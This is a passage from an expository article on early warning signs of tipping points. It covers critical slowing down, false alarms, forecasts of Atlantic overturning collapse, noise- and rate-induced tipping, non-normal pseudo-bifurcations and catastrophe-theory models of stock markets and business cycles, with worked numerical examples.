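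Correlated noise is a more serious problem. The formulas assume that each shock is independent of the last, but a warm year in the atmosphere tends to follow another warm year. Suppose the shocks themselves have a memory that fades at rate k. The correlation between readings one unit of time apart is then

(ke^(−r) − re^(−k))/(k − r)

For r = 2 and independent shocks, the correlation would be 0.14. With k = 0.5 it is 0.76, and an analyst who used the simple formula would estimate a recovery rate of 0.27 instead of 2. If k drifts from 2 to 0.5 while r stays at 2, the correlation rises from 0.41 to 0.76, and the variance rises by 60 per cent if the shocks keep the same variance. Both indicators then rise as they would before a bifurcation, although the system's stability has not changed. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) describes corrections that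 model the noise along with the system, but these need even more data.

### Missed events and false alarms

An upward trend in an indicator can also be due to chance. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so the indicator changes smoothly and often seems to have a trend. The usual test therefore compares the trend with those in artificial series that have similar fluctuations but no approaching bifurcation. Du Plessis and colleagues caution that the result depends on the method used to generate these series.

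Van der Bolt and colleagues used such a test to count missed events. They simulated an overharvested population that always collapsed, with 100 runs for each setting and 2,500 readings before each collapse. About 90 per cent of the runs showed a significant trend when the population responded quickly to changes, but only about 40 per cent did when it responded five times more slowly. Faster drift also reduced detection, from 100 per cent at the slowest rate to between 60 and 70 per cent at a rate eight times as high, partly because a faster approach leaves fewer readings.

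Even a test with few errors can produce mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 systems are approaching a fold, and the test detects 90 per cent of them and gives a false alarm for 2.5 per cent of the others. It produces 9 correct alarms and about 25 false ones. At the slow population's 40 per cent detection rate, only 4 alarms would be correct. This calculation assumes that the test is valid. Correlated noise would add false alarms, and fast forcing can too. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) finds that, in a simple Atlantic model, the classical indicators tend to flag runs that never tip.

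The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what people do in response. Du Plessis and colleagues note that if a precaution costs nothing, people should take it without waiting for a warning. If the measure is expensive, such as closing a fishery, a false alarm does real damage and makes the next warning less credible.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The most ambitious use of these signs has been to predict when the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures as a proxy for the circulation and extrapolated to a fold bifurcation. According to a literature survey by an AI research system, in *InternAgent-1.5* (2026), they forecast a collapse around 2057, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2025 to 2095.

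That interval is seventy years wide, and it holds only if the model behind it is right. Such dates are also sensitive to errors in the estimated recovery rates. Suppose a system has a recovery rate of 1 per year in one fifty-year window and 0.77 in the next. Near a fold under steady drift, the square of the rate falls along a straight line. The squares are 1 and about 0.6, so the line reaches zero 75 years after the middle of the second window, or 50 years after the record ends. If the first estimate is 20 per cent too high and the second 20 per cent too low, errors of about one standard error each, the line reaches zero 7 years before the record ends, even though the system has not collapsed. If the errors go the other way, the system seems to be getting more stable and the line gives no collapse date. Fitting the whole fold equation at once uses the data better than two windows do, but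 it is still limited by the information in the record.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times from historical data.

*Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (2026) points out that such forecasts represent the entire circulation by a single time series, averaged over one region of the North Atlantic. The choice of series matters. In the fold system studied by Hobden and colleagues, only one of the two variables gave a useful trend. Du Plessis and colleagues note that current datasets may in some cases lack the only informative quantities.

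The straight-line extrapolation can also fail, and Du Plessis and colleagues list three ways this can happen even when a bifurcation is ahead. The forcing may change speed or reverse, as it would if emissions fell. A different eigenvalue may become the leading one, as in the singular Hopf system. Or the system may still be too far from the bifurcation for the normal form to apply. The bifurcation also may not be a fold. In the climate model of Börner and colleagues, the strong circulation ends in a boundary crisis, for which the square-root law of the fold has no justification.

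Simulations give little support to long-range warnings. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) tested the standard indicators on 100,000 simulated series, half of which ended in a collapse, and found that they had no skill 200 years ahead. The delay between crossing the threshold and the collapse is also uncertain. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which the collapse came up to 1,300 years after the bifurcation, so even a correct date for the threshold might not show when the collapse would happen. The assessment has low confidence in any timing, partly because critics argue that correlated noise could produce the observed signals.

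Researchers still disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) is approaching a threshold. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues from warning signals that it is, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) argues that the circulation has not weakened. Both could be right, since a system approaching a fold can lose much of its stability while its state barely changes.

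*Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* reports that direct observations show no tipping event so far and only a weak downward trend, at the margin of statistical significance. The continuous record of the full circulation is just over two decades long, and detecting a long-term trend in its strength probably takes 30 to 70 years. A trend in the recovery rate is harder to detect than a trend in strength, so it will probably be at least the mid-2030s before the direct record can show whether recovery is slowing.

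## Regime shifts that cross no bifurcation

The warning signs in the last section assume that a parameter drifts slowly, an attractor weakens, and the system jumps when the attractor disappears. But a system can also jump when its attractor has lost no stability. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes bifurcation-induced tipping from noise-induced tipping, where random fluctuations push the system away from its attractor, and rate-induced tipping, where conditions change too fast for the system to follow. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) also lists shock-induced tipping, where one finite push sends the system into another basin of attraction.

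### One large shock

Let a system obey dx/dt = x − x³ and rest at −1, with the edge of its basin at 0. If an outside event pushes x up by 0.9, to −0.1, x returns to −1. If the push is 1.1, x lands at 0.1 and then follows

x(t) = 1/√(1 + 99e^(−2t))

which passes 0.9 after about 3 units of time and settles at 1.

The records before the two shocks are the same, and because the eigenvalue at −1 is −2 in both cases, the system recovers equally fast from small disturbances. A forecaster who knows the equation can calculate how large a push the system would survive, but not when a larger one will arrive. Unlike Sornette's ruler balanced on a finger, this system was nowhere near instability when the push of 1.1 tipped it.

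### Noise and waiting times

Many small shocks can do the work of a large one if enough of them happen to push the same way. The system dx/dt = x − x³ moves downhill on the potential V = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has valleys at −1 and 1 and a hilltop at 0. The hilltop is 0.25 higher than the valleys. Now add random shocks of strength s, as in the last section. Kramers's formula, which Troude and Sornette (2025), in *Phase Transitions Without Instability*, take as their starting point, gives the rate of jumps out of a valley:

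rate = (1/2π) √(V″(valley) · |V″(hilltop)|) e^(−2ΔV/s²)

Here ΔV is the height of the barrier, 0.25, and the two curvatures V″ have sizes 2 and 1. For s = 0.5 the exponent is −2 and the rate is 0.030, so the mean waiting time is about 33 units. For s = 0.25 the exponent is −8 and the mean wait is about 13,000. Halving the noise makes the wait 400 times as long. (The formula assumes a barrier that is high compared with the noise. At s = 0.5 this is only roughly true, and an exact calculation of the mean time from −1 to 1 gives 41.)

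No parameter changes in either case, and the risk of a jump does not grow over time, so there is no approach to detect. With s = 0.25, the chance of a jump in the next 100 time units is about 0.75 per cent, whether the system has just arrived or has been there for 10,000 units.

Noise can also act together with drift. The table gives the mean wait in the lower state when the equation includes the constant push a from the first section.

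| a | Height of the barrier | Mean wait, s = 0.25 | Mean wait, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 13,000 | 2 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | 0.158 | 760 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.2 | 0.082 | 80 | 7 × 10⁷ |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | too short for the formula | 1,300 |

If a rises by 0.001 per unit of time, a system with s = 0.1 will almost certainly still be in the lower state at a = 0.3 and will jump shortly before the fold at 0.385. With s = 0.25, it has a roughly even chance of jumping before a reaches 0.21, little more than halfway to the fold. It would be hard to attribute that jump to drift or noise alone.

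The recovery rate is a poor guide to this risk. Chekroun and Lucarini find that near a fold the barrier shrinks as the 3/2 power of the remaining distance, and so as the cube of the recovery rate. When the recovery rate has halved, the barrier has fallen to an eighth of its height, and the rate of noise-driven escape depends exponentially on that height.

### Conditions that change too fast

Rate-induced tipping needs neither noise nor a shock. Ashwin and colleagues use the example

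dx/dt = (x + p)² − m

where m is a positive constant and p rises at a steady rate q. With p frozen at any value, the system has a stable equilibrium at −p − √m and an unstable one at −p + √m. The eigenvalue of the stable one is −2√m whatever p is. Raising p therefore moves the equilibria along without weakening anything.

Whether x can keep up depends on q. Write y for x + p, and the equation becomes

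dy/dt = y² + q − m

If q is below m, y settles at −√(m − q), and x trails its moving equilibrium by a constant distance. If q is above m, y has no equilibrium, and x escapes its moving equilibrium for good if p keeps rising for long enough. In the table, m = 1 and the system starts at its stable equilibrium.

| q | Result | Time for which p must rise | Total rise in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x trails by 0.29 | No tipping | No limit |
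| 0.9 | x trails by 0.68 | No tipping | No limit |
| 1.1 | x escapes | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 2 | x escapes | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | x escapes | 0.46 | 2.3 |

At q = 0.9, p can rise by a thousand without causing a regime shift, but at q = 5 a rise of 2.3 causes one, because the edge of the basin overtakes the system before the system can move far enough to stay inside.

The equation for y in this example does have a fold bifurcation at q = m, as Ashwin and colleagues note, so the theory still applies if one treats the speed of change as the control parameter. But this works only when the speed is constant, and studying the system at fixed values of p would not reveal the fold.

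It is also unsafe to estimate the critical speed from small disturbances. The recovery rate is 2√m and the edge of the basin is 2√m away from the equilibrium, so a linear estimate gives a critical speed of 4m. This is four times the true value, because the pull back towards the equilibrium weakens with distance. An earlier shock lowers the critical speed further. With m = 1 and y starting at 0.5, the system tips at any speed above 0.75.

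*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* describes a less artificial case, a model of plants and herbivores. The herbivores thrive if plant growth speeds up gradually but die out if it speeds up too quickly, even though their old equilibrium never disappears or loses stability. They graze less on overgrown vegetation, which is poorer food and may hide predators. If growth speeds up suddenly, the plants can therefore grow faster than the herbivores eat them, and the herbivores then eat less, which lets the plants grow taller still. If a similar mechanism applied to the debts and food prices on Sornette and Cauwels's list, the speed of a rise would matter as well as the level it reaches.

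### Disturbances that grow before they die out

In a system with one variable, a small disturbance of a stable equilibrium shrinks from the start. With two variables it may grow first. Consider

dx/dt = −x + 10y
dy/dt = −2y

The eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so the equilibrium at (0, 0) is stable. Start with x = 0 and y = 1. Then y shrinks like e^(−2t), but

x = 10(e^(−t) − e^(−2t))

which climbs to 2.5 at t = 0.69 before it dies out.

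This follows from the eigenvectors. The first, (1, 0), decays at rate 1, and the second, (−10, 1), decays at rate 2. The starting disturbance is ten times the first plus the second, so their x components initially cancel. Because the second decays faster, it soon cancels only part of the first, and x moves away from zero.

Cancellation on this scale is possible because the two eigenvectors are less than 6 degrees apart. A matrix is *normal* if its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to each other, and *non-normal* otherwise. A real matrix A is normal exactly when it commutes with its transpose, AAᵀ = AᵀA. A common measure of non-normality is the *condition number* κ of the matrix whose columns are the unit eigenvectors. κ is the ratio of the most to the least that this matrix stretches any vector. It is 1 for a normal matrix and about 20 in the example.

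The example has only one attractor, so this growth is not a regime shift. In a nonlinear system, the same growth could cause one. If the basin of attraction ended at x = 2, a disturbance of 1 in y would carry the system out of it.

Noise continually triggers the same mechanism. Suppose both variables receive independent shocks of strength s, and the coupling rises from 0 to 10. The eigenvalues stay at −1 and −2, but the variance of x rises from 0.5s² to 8.8s², and the correlation between readings of x one unit of time apart rises from 0.37 to 0.59. An analyst who recorded only x and applied the one-variable formula to these correlations would conclude that the recovery rate had fallen from 1 to 0.53.

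### Pseudo-bifurcations

*Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera, Wu and Sornette, 2024) uses this mechanism as a general objection to the standard warning signs. It defines a *pseudo-bifurcation* as a passing episode that resembles a bifurcation but comes from non-normality, with no change in the stability of the equilibrium.

Their main tool is a reduction to two variables:

dn/dt = −αn + r/κ + noise
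dr/dt = κn − αr + noise

The *non-normal mode* n strongly drives the *reaction* r, but r has little effect on n. The eigenvalues, −α + 1 and −α − 1, do not depend on κ, so a bifurcation would occur at α = 1 whatever the value of κ. The derivation assumes that a single direction accounts for most of the non-normality. Troude and colleagues still found bursts of growth in a ten-variable simulation without that assumption.

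The reaction can grow temporarily when κ exceeds

κ_c = α + √(α² − 1)

This is also the value of κ above which some small disturbances grow from the start. The earlier example has α = 3 after a change of time unit, so its threshold is about 5.8, well below its κ of 20. Far above the threshold, the variance of r grows in proportion to κ².

The paper's argument rests on three propositions.

1. *The usual warning signs appear in bursts even if nothing in the system changes.* Troude and colleagues simulated ten variables with eigenvalues from −1 to −10. With κ = 30, the average of the variables made large excursions. During these, a one-variable fit gave an eigenvalue near zero and a raised variance. With κ = 1 and everything else equal, the excursions were absent.

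2. *The signs are stronger and last longer if κ rises while the eigenvalues stay fixed.* In another simulation, such a system produced nearly the same trends as systems approaching a fold, a transcritical bifurcation and two kinds of pitchfork. The match is less surprising than it looks, since the researchers chose κ at each moment so that the theoretical variances would agree. They showed that a false alarm of this kind is possible, but not how often one happens.

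3. *Every system with more than one variable enters the pseudo-bifurcation regime before it reaches a true bifurcation.* The reason is that κ_c falls to 1 as α falls to 1, so any κ above 1 eventually exceeds it. How early this happens varies enormously. A system with κ = 10 enters the regime at α = 5.05, far from the bifurcation. With κ = 1.1 it enters at α = 1.0045, when the bifurcation has practically arrived. An exactly normal system never enters.

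That range also weakens the claim that pseudo-bifurcations are probably far more common than bifurcations. Troude and colleagues support it partly by noting that almost all matrices are non-normal, but that includes matrices with κ = 1.01, which produce no significant illusion. The claim depends on how often κ exceeds κ_c in real systems, which has to be measured. Their better argument is that real networks tend to be hierarchical, with some members influencing many others and receiving little influence in return. This kind of structure makes κ large.

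### Brain recordings during seizures

The empirical evidence comes from epilepsy, where earlier studies disagree about whether critical slowing down precedes seizures. Troude and colleagues used recordings of one patient from the Children's Hospital Boston, taken with 23 electrodes at 256 readings per second. They estimated κ by fitting a linear model to 40-second windows.

In the seizure examined most closely, κ rose sharply at onset and stayed high long after the visible symptoms had ended. During that seizure, but not before it, the state moved in regular loops in the plane of n and r, and the non-normal mode ran about 0.1 seconds ahead of the average signal. Average κ was also higher during the patient's six recorded seizures than before them.

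This is reasonable evidence that seizures involve strong non-normal growth, but weaker evidence about warning signs, because a rise in κ at the onset cannot explain signs that come before it. The 0.1-second lead concerns swings within a seizure that has already begun. A linear model may also fit a seizure badly, since brain activity is then far from its resting state. Ruling out a bifurcation would also require showing that the leading eigenvalue stayed away from zero, but the results concern κ. Data from one patient are too few to settle a dispute about epilepsy, and they are even weaker evidence about markets.

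### What changes in Sornette's position

Sornette had argued that systems change regime in only a few ways and that each way has recognisable signs. *Illusions of Criticality* contradicts the second claim. A system that stays at a constant distance from any threshold can still show slower recovery and larger fluctuations, so these signs do not establish that a threshold is near. The paper also objects that the bifurcation account needs a well-defined control parameter and something that pushes it towards its critical value, and that both are hard to verify.

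The first link suffers as well. In *Phase Transitions Without Instability*, Troude and Sornette argue that a system can jump between two states that both remain stable, because non-normality amplifies the noise. If the driving variable recovers quickly, the noise variance s² is in effect multiplied by

1 + (κ/κ_c)²

where κ_c is now a threshold specific to their model. Take the double well from the start of this section, with s = 0.25 and a mean wait of 13,000. If κ is 1.7 times the threshold, the effective noise is about 0.5 and the mean wait falls to 33. Troude and Sornette (2025), in *Accelerated Transition Rates in Generalized Kramers Problems for Non-Variational, Non-Normal Systems*, add that the exponential gain ends once the amplified noise is larger than the barrier. From there on the rate grows only like κ².

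Troude and Sornette present this as a new class of phase transition, but it is also noise-induced tipping with added amplification, since it still needs noise and a second attractor. They apply it to the speed at which cells switch chemical marks on DNA, and only suggest that it might also operate in financial crashes and social upheavals.

Troude and colleagues accept that some regime shifts are true bifurcations, including the overgrowth of coral reefs by algae and the collapse of Newfoundland's cod, and that the Atlantic circulation may be another case. They dispute estimates of how close a system is to its bifurcation, and expect those estimates to be biased towards alarm. Sornette has not entirely dropped the older view, as his *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) still relies on the usual warning signs.

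### Telling the two cases apart

As a remedy, Troude and colleagues propose recording many variables and estimating the whole matrix of interactions. They look for the pair of perpendicular directions in which one drives the other most strongly, and compute κ from the strengths of the influence each way. The warning signs come from non-normality if κ rises while the leading eigenvalue stays constant, whereas a rise in the eigenvalue towards zero means that a bifurcation is approaching. Timing is a second clue, because movement along the non-normal mode comes before the burst. In tests on artificial data with known κ, their estimate was generally more accurate than the direct calculation for values up to about 200.

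Chekroun and Lucarini studied the same two-variable model in a September 2026 reply and confirmed the false alarm. In one simulation they raised κ from 1 to 100 with the leading eigenvalue fixed at −0.5. In the other they kept κ at 1 and moved the eigenvalue from −0.5 to −0.01.

| Measured in r | κ rises, eigenvalue fixed | κ fixed, eigenvalue nears zero |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in variance | 980-fold | 8.7-fold |
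| Correlation of successive readings | 0.991 to 0.9997 | 0.983 to 0.9981 |
| Recovery rate fitted from both variables | 0.480 to 0.487 | 0.497 to 0.048 |
| Their index | 1.1 to about 230 | about 0.5 throughout |

The recovery rate fitted from both variables correctly identifies the endangered system, whereas using variance or correlation would lead to the wrong choice.

The index in the last row is the slowest recovery rate times the variance, divided by the rate at which noise adds variance. For a single variable with independent shocks it is rV/(s²/2), which equals 1 by the variance formula of the last section. Chekroun and Lucarini prove that it cannot exceed 1 in a reversible system, one whose fluctuations look the same when time runs backwards. A higher value therefore shows that slow recovery alone does not explain the variance. In the example with dx/dt = −x + 10y and equal shocks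 to both variables, the index is 17.7 for x. The index cannot rule out a bifurcation, because a strongly non-normal system can also lose its stability, so one needs the recovery rate too.

They also suggest measuring a better quantity, which in the same example is the combination u = x + 10y. Apart from the noise, u obeys du/dt = −u, so its autocorrelation gives the true recovery rate, although its variance is still inflated. Finding this combination requires knowing the coupling.

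Autocorrelation can separate the two cases if the readings are far enough apart, so their conclusion that no care in estimating variance and autocorrelation could do so is too pessimistic. They find that in the non-normal case the overall correlation time of r levels off, rising only from 1.73 to 2.40 however large κ becomes. Near a bifurcation it grows without limit. The correlations in the table look alike because the readings were only 0.02 units of time apart. With readings one unit apart, the correlation in the final state would be 0.74 in the non-normal case and 0.99 in the bifurcation case.

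The amount of data needed is the larger obstacle. Chekroun and Lucarini used windows of 100,000 readings, with each window spanning 1,000 recovery times, so that short records would not obscure the comparison. For an economy that takes a year to recover from a shock, one such window would span 1,000 years.

Extra variables can hide a bifurcation as well as imitate one. Morr, Boers and Ashwin (2023) show that noise in other directions can keep both variance and autocorrelation from signalling a fold, even though the system without noise reduces to one variable near the fold. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that stable, fast-moving parts of a system can mask the weakening part for most of the approach to the bifurcation. For example, suppose the measured quantity is the sum of a weakening part with noise of strength 0.1 and an independent, stable part with noise of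 strength 1 and recovery rate 1. As the recovery rate of the weakening part falls from 1 to 0.1, its variance rises tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, but the variance of the sum rises only from 0.505 to 0.55.

Epidemiologists can use false alarms of a bifurcation to forecast changes in case numbers. *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (Looker, Rock and Dyson, 2026) studies a standard epidemic model in which fluctuations can grow for a while as infections rise and fall, without any bifurcation of the equilibrium, and uses this growth to anticipate peaks and troughs in cases. This is useful because health services need to know that a wave is coming whether or not a bifurcation causes it.

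## Bifurcation models of economies and markets

Ocean models take their equations largely from physics, but nobody has such equations for an economy. An economist who wants to use bifurcation theory therefore has to choose the state variable, the rule and the control parameters, and then find data for them. The mathematician Christopher Zeeman made the first published attempt in 1974, with a model of a stock exchange. He had coined the name *catastrophe theory* for Thom's classification and its applications. In a popular article in 1976, he wrote that the theory could provide "a mathematical language for the hitherto 'inexact' sciences".

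### A stock exchange on a cusp

Zeeman divided investors into two groups. *Fundamentalists* estimate what shares are worth and buy when the price is lower. *Chartists* follow the trend and buy because the price is rising. The state variable J is the rate at which the share index changes, so it is positive in a bull market and negative in a bear market. One control parameter, F, is the fundamentalists' excess demand for shares, and the other, C, is the weight of the chartists. Barunik and Vosvrda (2009), in *Can a stochastic cusp catastrophe model explain stock market crashes?*, write the model as the cusp equation, with J, F and C in place of x, a and b:

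dJ/dt = F + CJ − J³

J rises and falls smoothly with F when there are few chartists. With many chartists, the market can have two attractors, a boom and a slump, because their orders follow a trend in either direction and keep it going.

Zeeman assumed that J adjusts to F and C almost at once, whereas F and C take weeks or months to respond to J. Rising prices attract chartists. After a large rise, the fundamentalists decide that shares are too dear and sell. The values in the table are invented, but the sequence is Zeeman's. (C counts from the level at which a second attractor becomes possible, so it can be negative.)

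| Stage | F | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet market | 0.1 | −1 | 0.10 |
| Chartists join the rise | 0.1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Fundamentalists sell | −0.3 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Fundamentalists sell a little more | −0.4 | 1 | −1.16 |
| Chartists leave | −0.4 | −1 | −0.36 |
| Fundamentalists return | 0.1 | −1 | 0.10 |

The first wave of selling slows the boom by a quarter. The second is much smaller, but it pushes the market past the fold at F = −0.385 and turns the boom into a slump. The market recovers without a jump because the chartists' departure moves it around the tip of the cusp.

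With C = 1, J cannot fall below 0.577 while the boom lasts, so the model's index is still rising just before the crash. In many historical bubbles, however, prices first fell slowly for a time, as Rosser (2003) notes in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*. In 1987 the American market peaked in August and declined gradually until it crashed on 19 October. Rosser had earlier extended Zeeman's model to Thom's butterfly catastrophe, which needs four control parameters, to allow for such declines.

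Even two variables are hard to measure. No exchange records which orders come from chartists, and the same person can be a chartist one month and a fundamentalist the next. Accounts of the model also disagree on what C is. Rosser describes it as the chartists' excess demand, while Barunik and Vosvrda describe it as the proportion of speculative money in the market.

### Recessions and depressions

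The economist Hal Varian published a model of business cycles in 1979 that Rosser considers perhaps the most influential application of catastrophe theory in economics. National income y is the fast variable, and the stock of capital k, such as machines and buildings, is the slow one. In terms of saving S and investment I, the model is

dy/dt = s[I(y, k) − S(y)]
dk/dt = I(y, k) − I₀

where s is a large number and I₀ is the investment needed to replace worn-out capital. Income grows when firms want to invest more than households save. Varian took from earlier work the assumption that investment follows an S-shaped curve, responding strongly to income in the middle range and weakly at either end.

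This produces a recession if, for example, investment is 0.4 tanh(y) − k and saving is 0.2y, with y, k and investment measured from their normal levels. (The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.) Where the investment curve is steepest, an extra unit of income raises investment by 0.4 but saving by only 0.2, which gives the economy two attractors. In the upper one, firms invest more than they need for replacement, so k grows. When k reaches 0.107, the upper attractor vanishes in a fold and income drops from 0.88 to −2.51. Firms then let capital wear out until k falls to −0.107, where the lower attractor vanishes and income jumps to 2.51.

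Varian then made consumption also depend on wealth. If a crash destroys a lot of wealth, households save a larger share of any extra income. Once that share exceeds 0.4 in the example, the saving curve is steeper than the investment curve everywhere, and each value of k has only one equilibrium. The economy can then recover only gradually, without a jump back to high income, which is how Varian distinguished a depression from an ordinary recession. Wealth has the same role as the chartists in Zeeman's model.

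Varian's control parameters, the capital stock and household wealth, are far easier to measure than Zeeman's because statisticians publish estimates of them. The investment curve is hard to estimate. Whether the economy has two attractors depends on the curve's slope at middle incomes, but an economy with two attractors jumps across that range, leaving few data from which to estimate the slope.

In both models the state variable also moves the control parameters. Wagener (2013), in *Regime shifts*, calls it a common fallacy to imagine the parameter drifting slowly and forget that it then interacts with the rest of the system. The jumps still occur despite this interaction if the parameter changes slowly enough, which is why Varian needed s to be large. But the timing of a crash then depends on how fast chartists arrive or capital accumulates, which the cusp equation does not specify.

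### The attack on catastrophe theory

In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published a general attack on applied catastrophe theory, and over the following decade most economists dropped the subject.

One criticism in Sussmann and Zahler's (1978) *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* is that the models explain nothing. Using a model of war as their example, they argue that its catastrophes are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". The criticism is fair when applied to the crash in Zeeman's model, since Zeeman knew that markets crash and chose a surface with a jump in it. But the cusp also implies that a boom with few chartists ends gradually, and that raising F back to its value just before the crash will not restore the boom. Anyone with data on F and C could test both implications.

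Critics also attacked Zeeman's data. To model the 1972 riots at Gartree Prison, he measured "alienation" by punishment plus segregation, and "tension" by sickness plus applications to the governor plus welfare visits. The critics called these variables arbitrary and the statistical methods improper, and Rosser accepts most of this. Prison records of how many inmates reported sick cannot establish that sickness belongs in the control parameter of a cusp.

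Sussmann and Zahler also argued that one can fit a surface to any set of points, so a local estimate never confirms the global shape. Rosser replies that this would rule out testing any nonlinear model in economics, which is a good reply on statistical grounds. But the objection still has more force against bifurcation models than against others, because the theorems justify a cusp only near the cusp point. A modeller who draws the whole surface, including the slump into which the market falls, has assumed its shape away from that point.

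Critics also objected that Thom's classification requires a potential, which Rosser calls a serious problem for many economic applications. Yves Balasko, who had himself applied the theory to economic equilibrium, came to agree with them. The objection does not apply to Zeeman's and Varian's models, because each has a single fast variable, and an equation of the form dx/dt = f(x) always has a potential, equal to minus the integral of f. A market in which many prices affect one another has no potential in general, but close to a fold the reduction theorem leaves a single-variable equation, which does have one. The objection therefore matters more for the umbilics, which need two state variables, than for the fold and the cusp.

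Some modellers used time as a control parameter, which the theory does not allow, and Rosser agrees with the critics that these models were not really catastrophe theory. The critics also pointed out that Thom's list omits many bifurcations. This refutes the claim that catastrophe theory covers every kind of sudden change, but it is not an objection to using the theory where it fits.

Zahler and Sussmann directly attacked only one economic model, that of the stock exchange. They called it "unscientific" because its chartists lack rational expectations, meaning that they don't make the best use of their information. This objection was close to orthodoxy in 1977, but became much less so after the economist Fischer Black suggested in 1986 that "noise traders" might exist, and after the crash of 1987. Rosser now finds the objection silly, and points out that models with fundamentalists and chartists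 have become commonplace. He is right about that, but the existence of chartists does not show that their number crossed a threshold in 1987.

Thom conceded in 1983 that the critics were essentially right about the models' practical inadequacy, but defended catastrophe theory as a way of classifying similar situations. Rosser concludes that economists discarded the useful parts of the theory along with the flawed ones, and should use it where a system has few dimensions and a potential function. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* gives economists a step-by-step procedure for using the theory but finds its relevance limited. The dispute is not quite over, as Velupillai (2025) returns to Rosser's work on discontinuities in economic theory in *John Barkley Rosser, Jr*.

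### Fitting the cusp to stock market data

Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, blames much of the hostility on simplistic applications that were unsuited to statistical estimation. The statistician Loren Cobb had removed part of that obstacle around 1980 by adding random shocks to the cusp equation:

dx = (a + bx − x³) dt + s dW

If a and b stay fixed, x spends its time in different places in proportion to

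e^(−2V/s²), where V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

This curve has one hump when a and b lie outside the wedge of the cusp and two when they lie inside it, one for each attractor. For example, with a = 0, b = 1 and s = 0.5, the humps at −1 and 1 are about seven times as high as the dip between them.

The method also avoids having to name the control parameters in advance. The analyst takes several measured quantities z₁, z₂ and so on, and sets

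a = a₀ + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …
b = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the observed record most probable. This requires assuming that x settles much faster than the measured quantities change and that the shocks have constant strength.

In an early application that Rosser describes, Fischer and Jammernegg (1986) used American inflation data from 1957 to 1983. They placed the cusp point at an unemployment rate and an expected inflation rate of about 7 per cent each. On their account, inflation jumped to the upper attractor in 1973–74, came down, jumped again at the end of 1977, and then declined gradually after 1980 as the economy went round the cusp point. This is a better test than most because governments measure unemployment, a control parameter, every month. But the data contain only two upward jumps in 26 years, which is little evidence for estimating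 the shape of a surface.

Barunik and Vosvrda were the first to try to fit the stochastic cusp to a stock market. Their state variable was the daily return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They used the trading volume in rising shares relative to that in falling shares as a proxy for the fundamentalists, and the *put/call ratio* as a proxy for the chartists. This ratio compares trade in options that pay off when prices fall with trade in options that pay off when prices rise. They expected the cusp to fit the crash of October 1987, which they thought had come from inside the market, but not the fall after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

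They compared the cusp with a linear regression and a logistic curve. The comparison with the logistic curve is more important, because that curve can be very steep but never jumps. *Realizing stock market crashes* (Barunik and Kukacka, 2013) later repeated the comparison on data from 1984 to 2010. The table gives the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra coefficients. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

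| Data | Best cusp | Logistic curve | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–88, daily returns | 629 | 830 | 1,334 |
| 2001–02, daily returns | 615 | 499 | 1,531 |
| Half a year around the 1987 crash, adjusted for volatility | 192 | 226 | 427 |
| Half a year in 2008, adjusted for volatility | 196 | 198 | 380 |
| 1984–2010, adjusted for volatility | 9,482 | 11,790 | 15,280 |
| 1984–2010, daily returns | 15,478 | 11,312 | 15,632 |

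The cusp model fits the data better than the logistic curve in 1987 and worse in 2001, as Barunik and Vosvrda had expected. In 2008 the two fit almost equally well. Barunik and Kukacka suggest that the falls of 2008 began outside the stock market, with the collapse of house prices.

The result for 1987 is not good evidence of a second attractor, although it looks strong, because it relies on a single day. The published coefficients imply that one fitted attractor corresponds to an ordinary day and the other to a day on which the index falls by roughly 15 per cent, with the dividing line near 10 per cent. In those two years the index fell by more than 10 per cent only on 19 October 1987, and it rose the next day. In Zeeman's model, the slump should have lasted until F or C changed, which takes weeks or months.

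The coefficients also do not describe a market that speculators pushed towards a threshold. In the best fit, b is 4.88 when both measured quantities are zero, which is far inside the region with two attractors, and only an exceptional day in the options market would bring b down to zero. In a larger version with five measured quantities, dropping the put/call ratio leaves the score at 594. Dropping the volume in rising and falling shares reduces the fraction of the variation that the model explains from 0.76 to 0.39, and from 0.81 to 0.05 in the 2001 data. But that quantity is hardly a cause of the day's return, because the index will nearly always have fallen on a day when most of the trade is in falling shares.

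The stochastic cusp also requires shocks of constant strength, whereas stock markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Barunik and Kukacka found in simulations that changing volatility blurred the two humps into one and made the estimated coefficients badly wrong. They therefore divided each day's return by that day's volatility, calculated from price changes over five-minute intervals, and fitted the cusp to the result.

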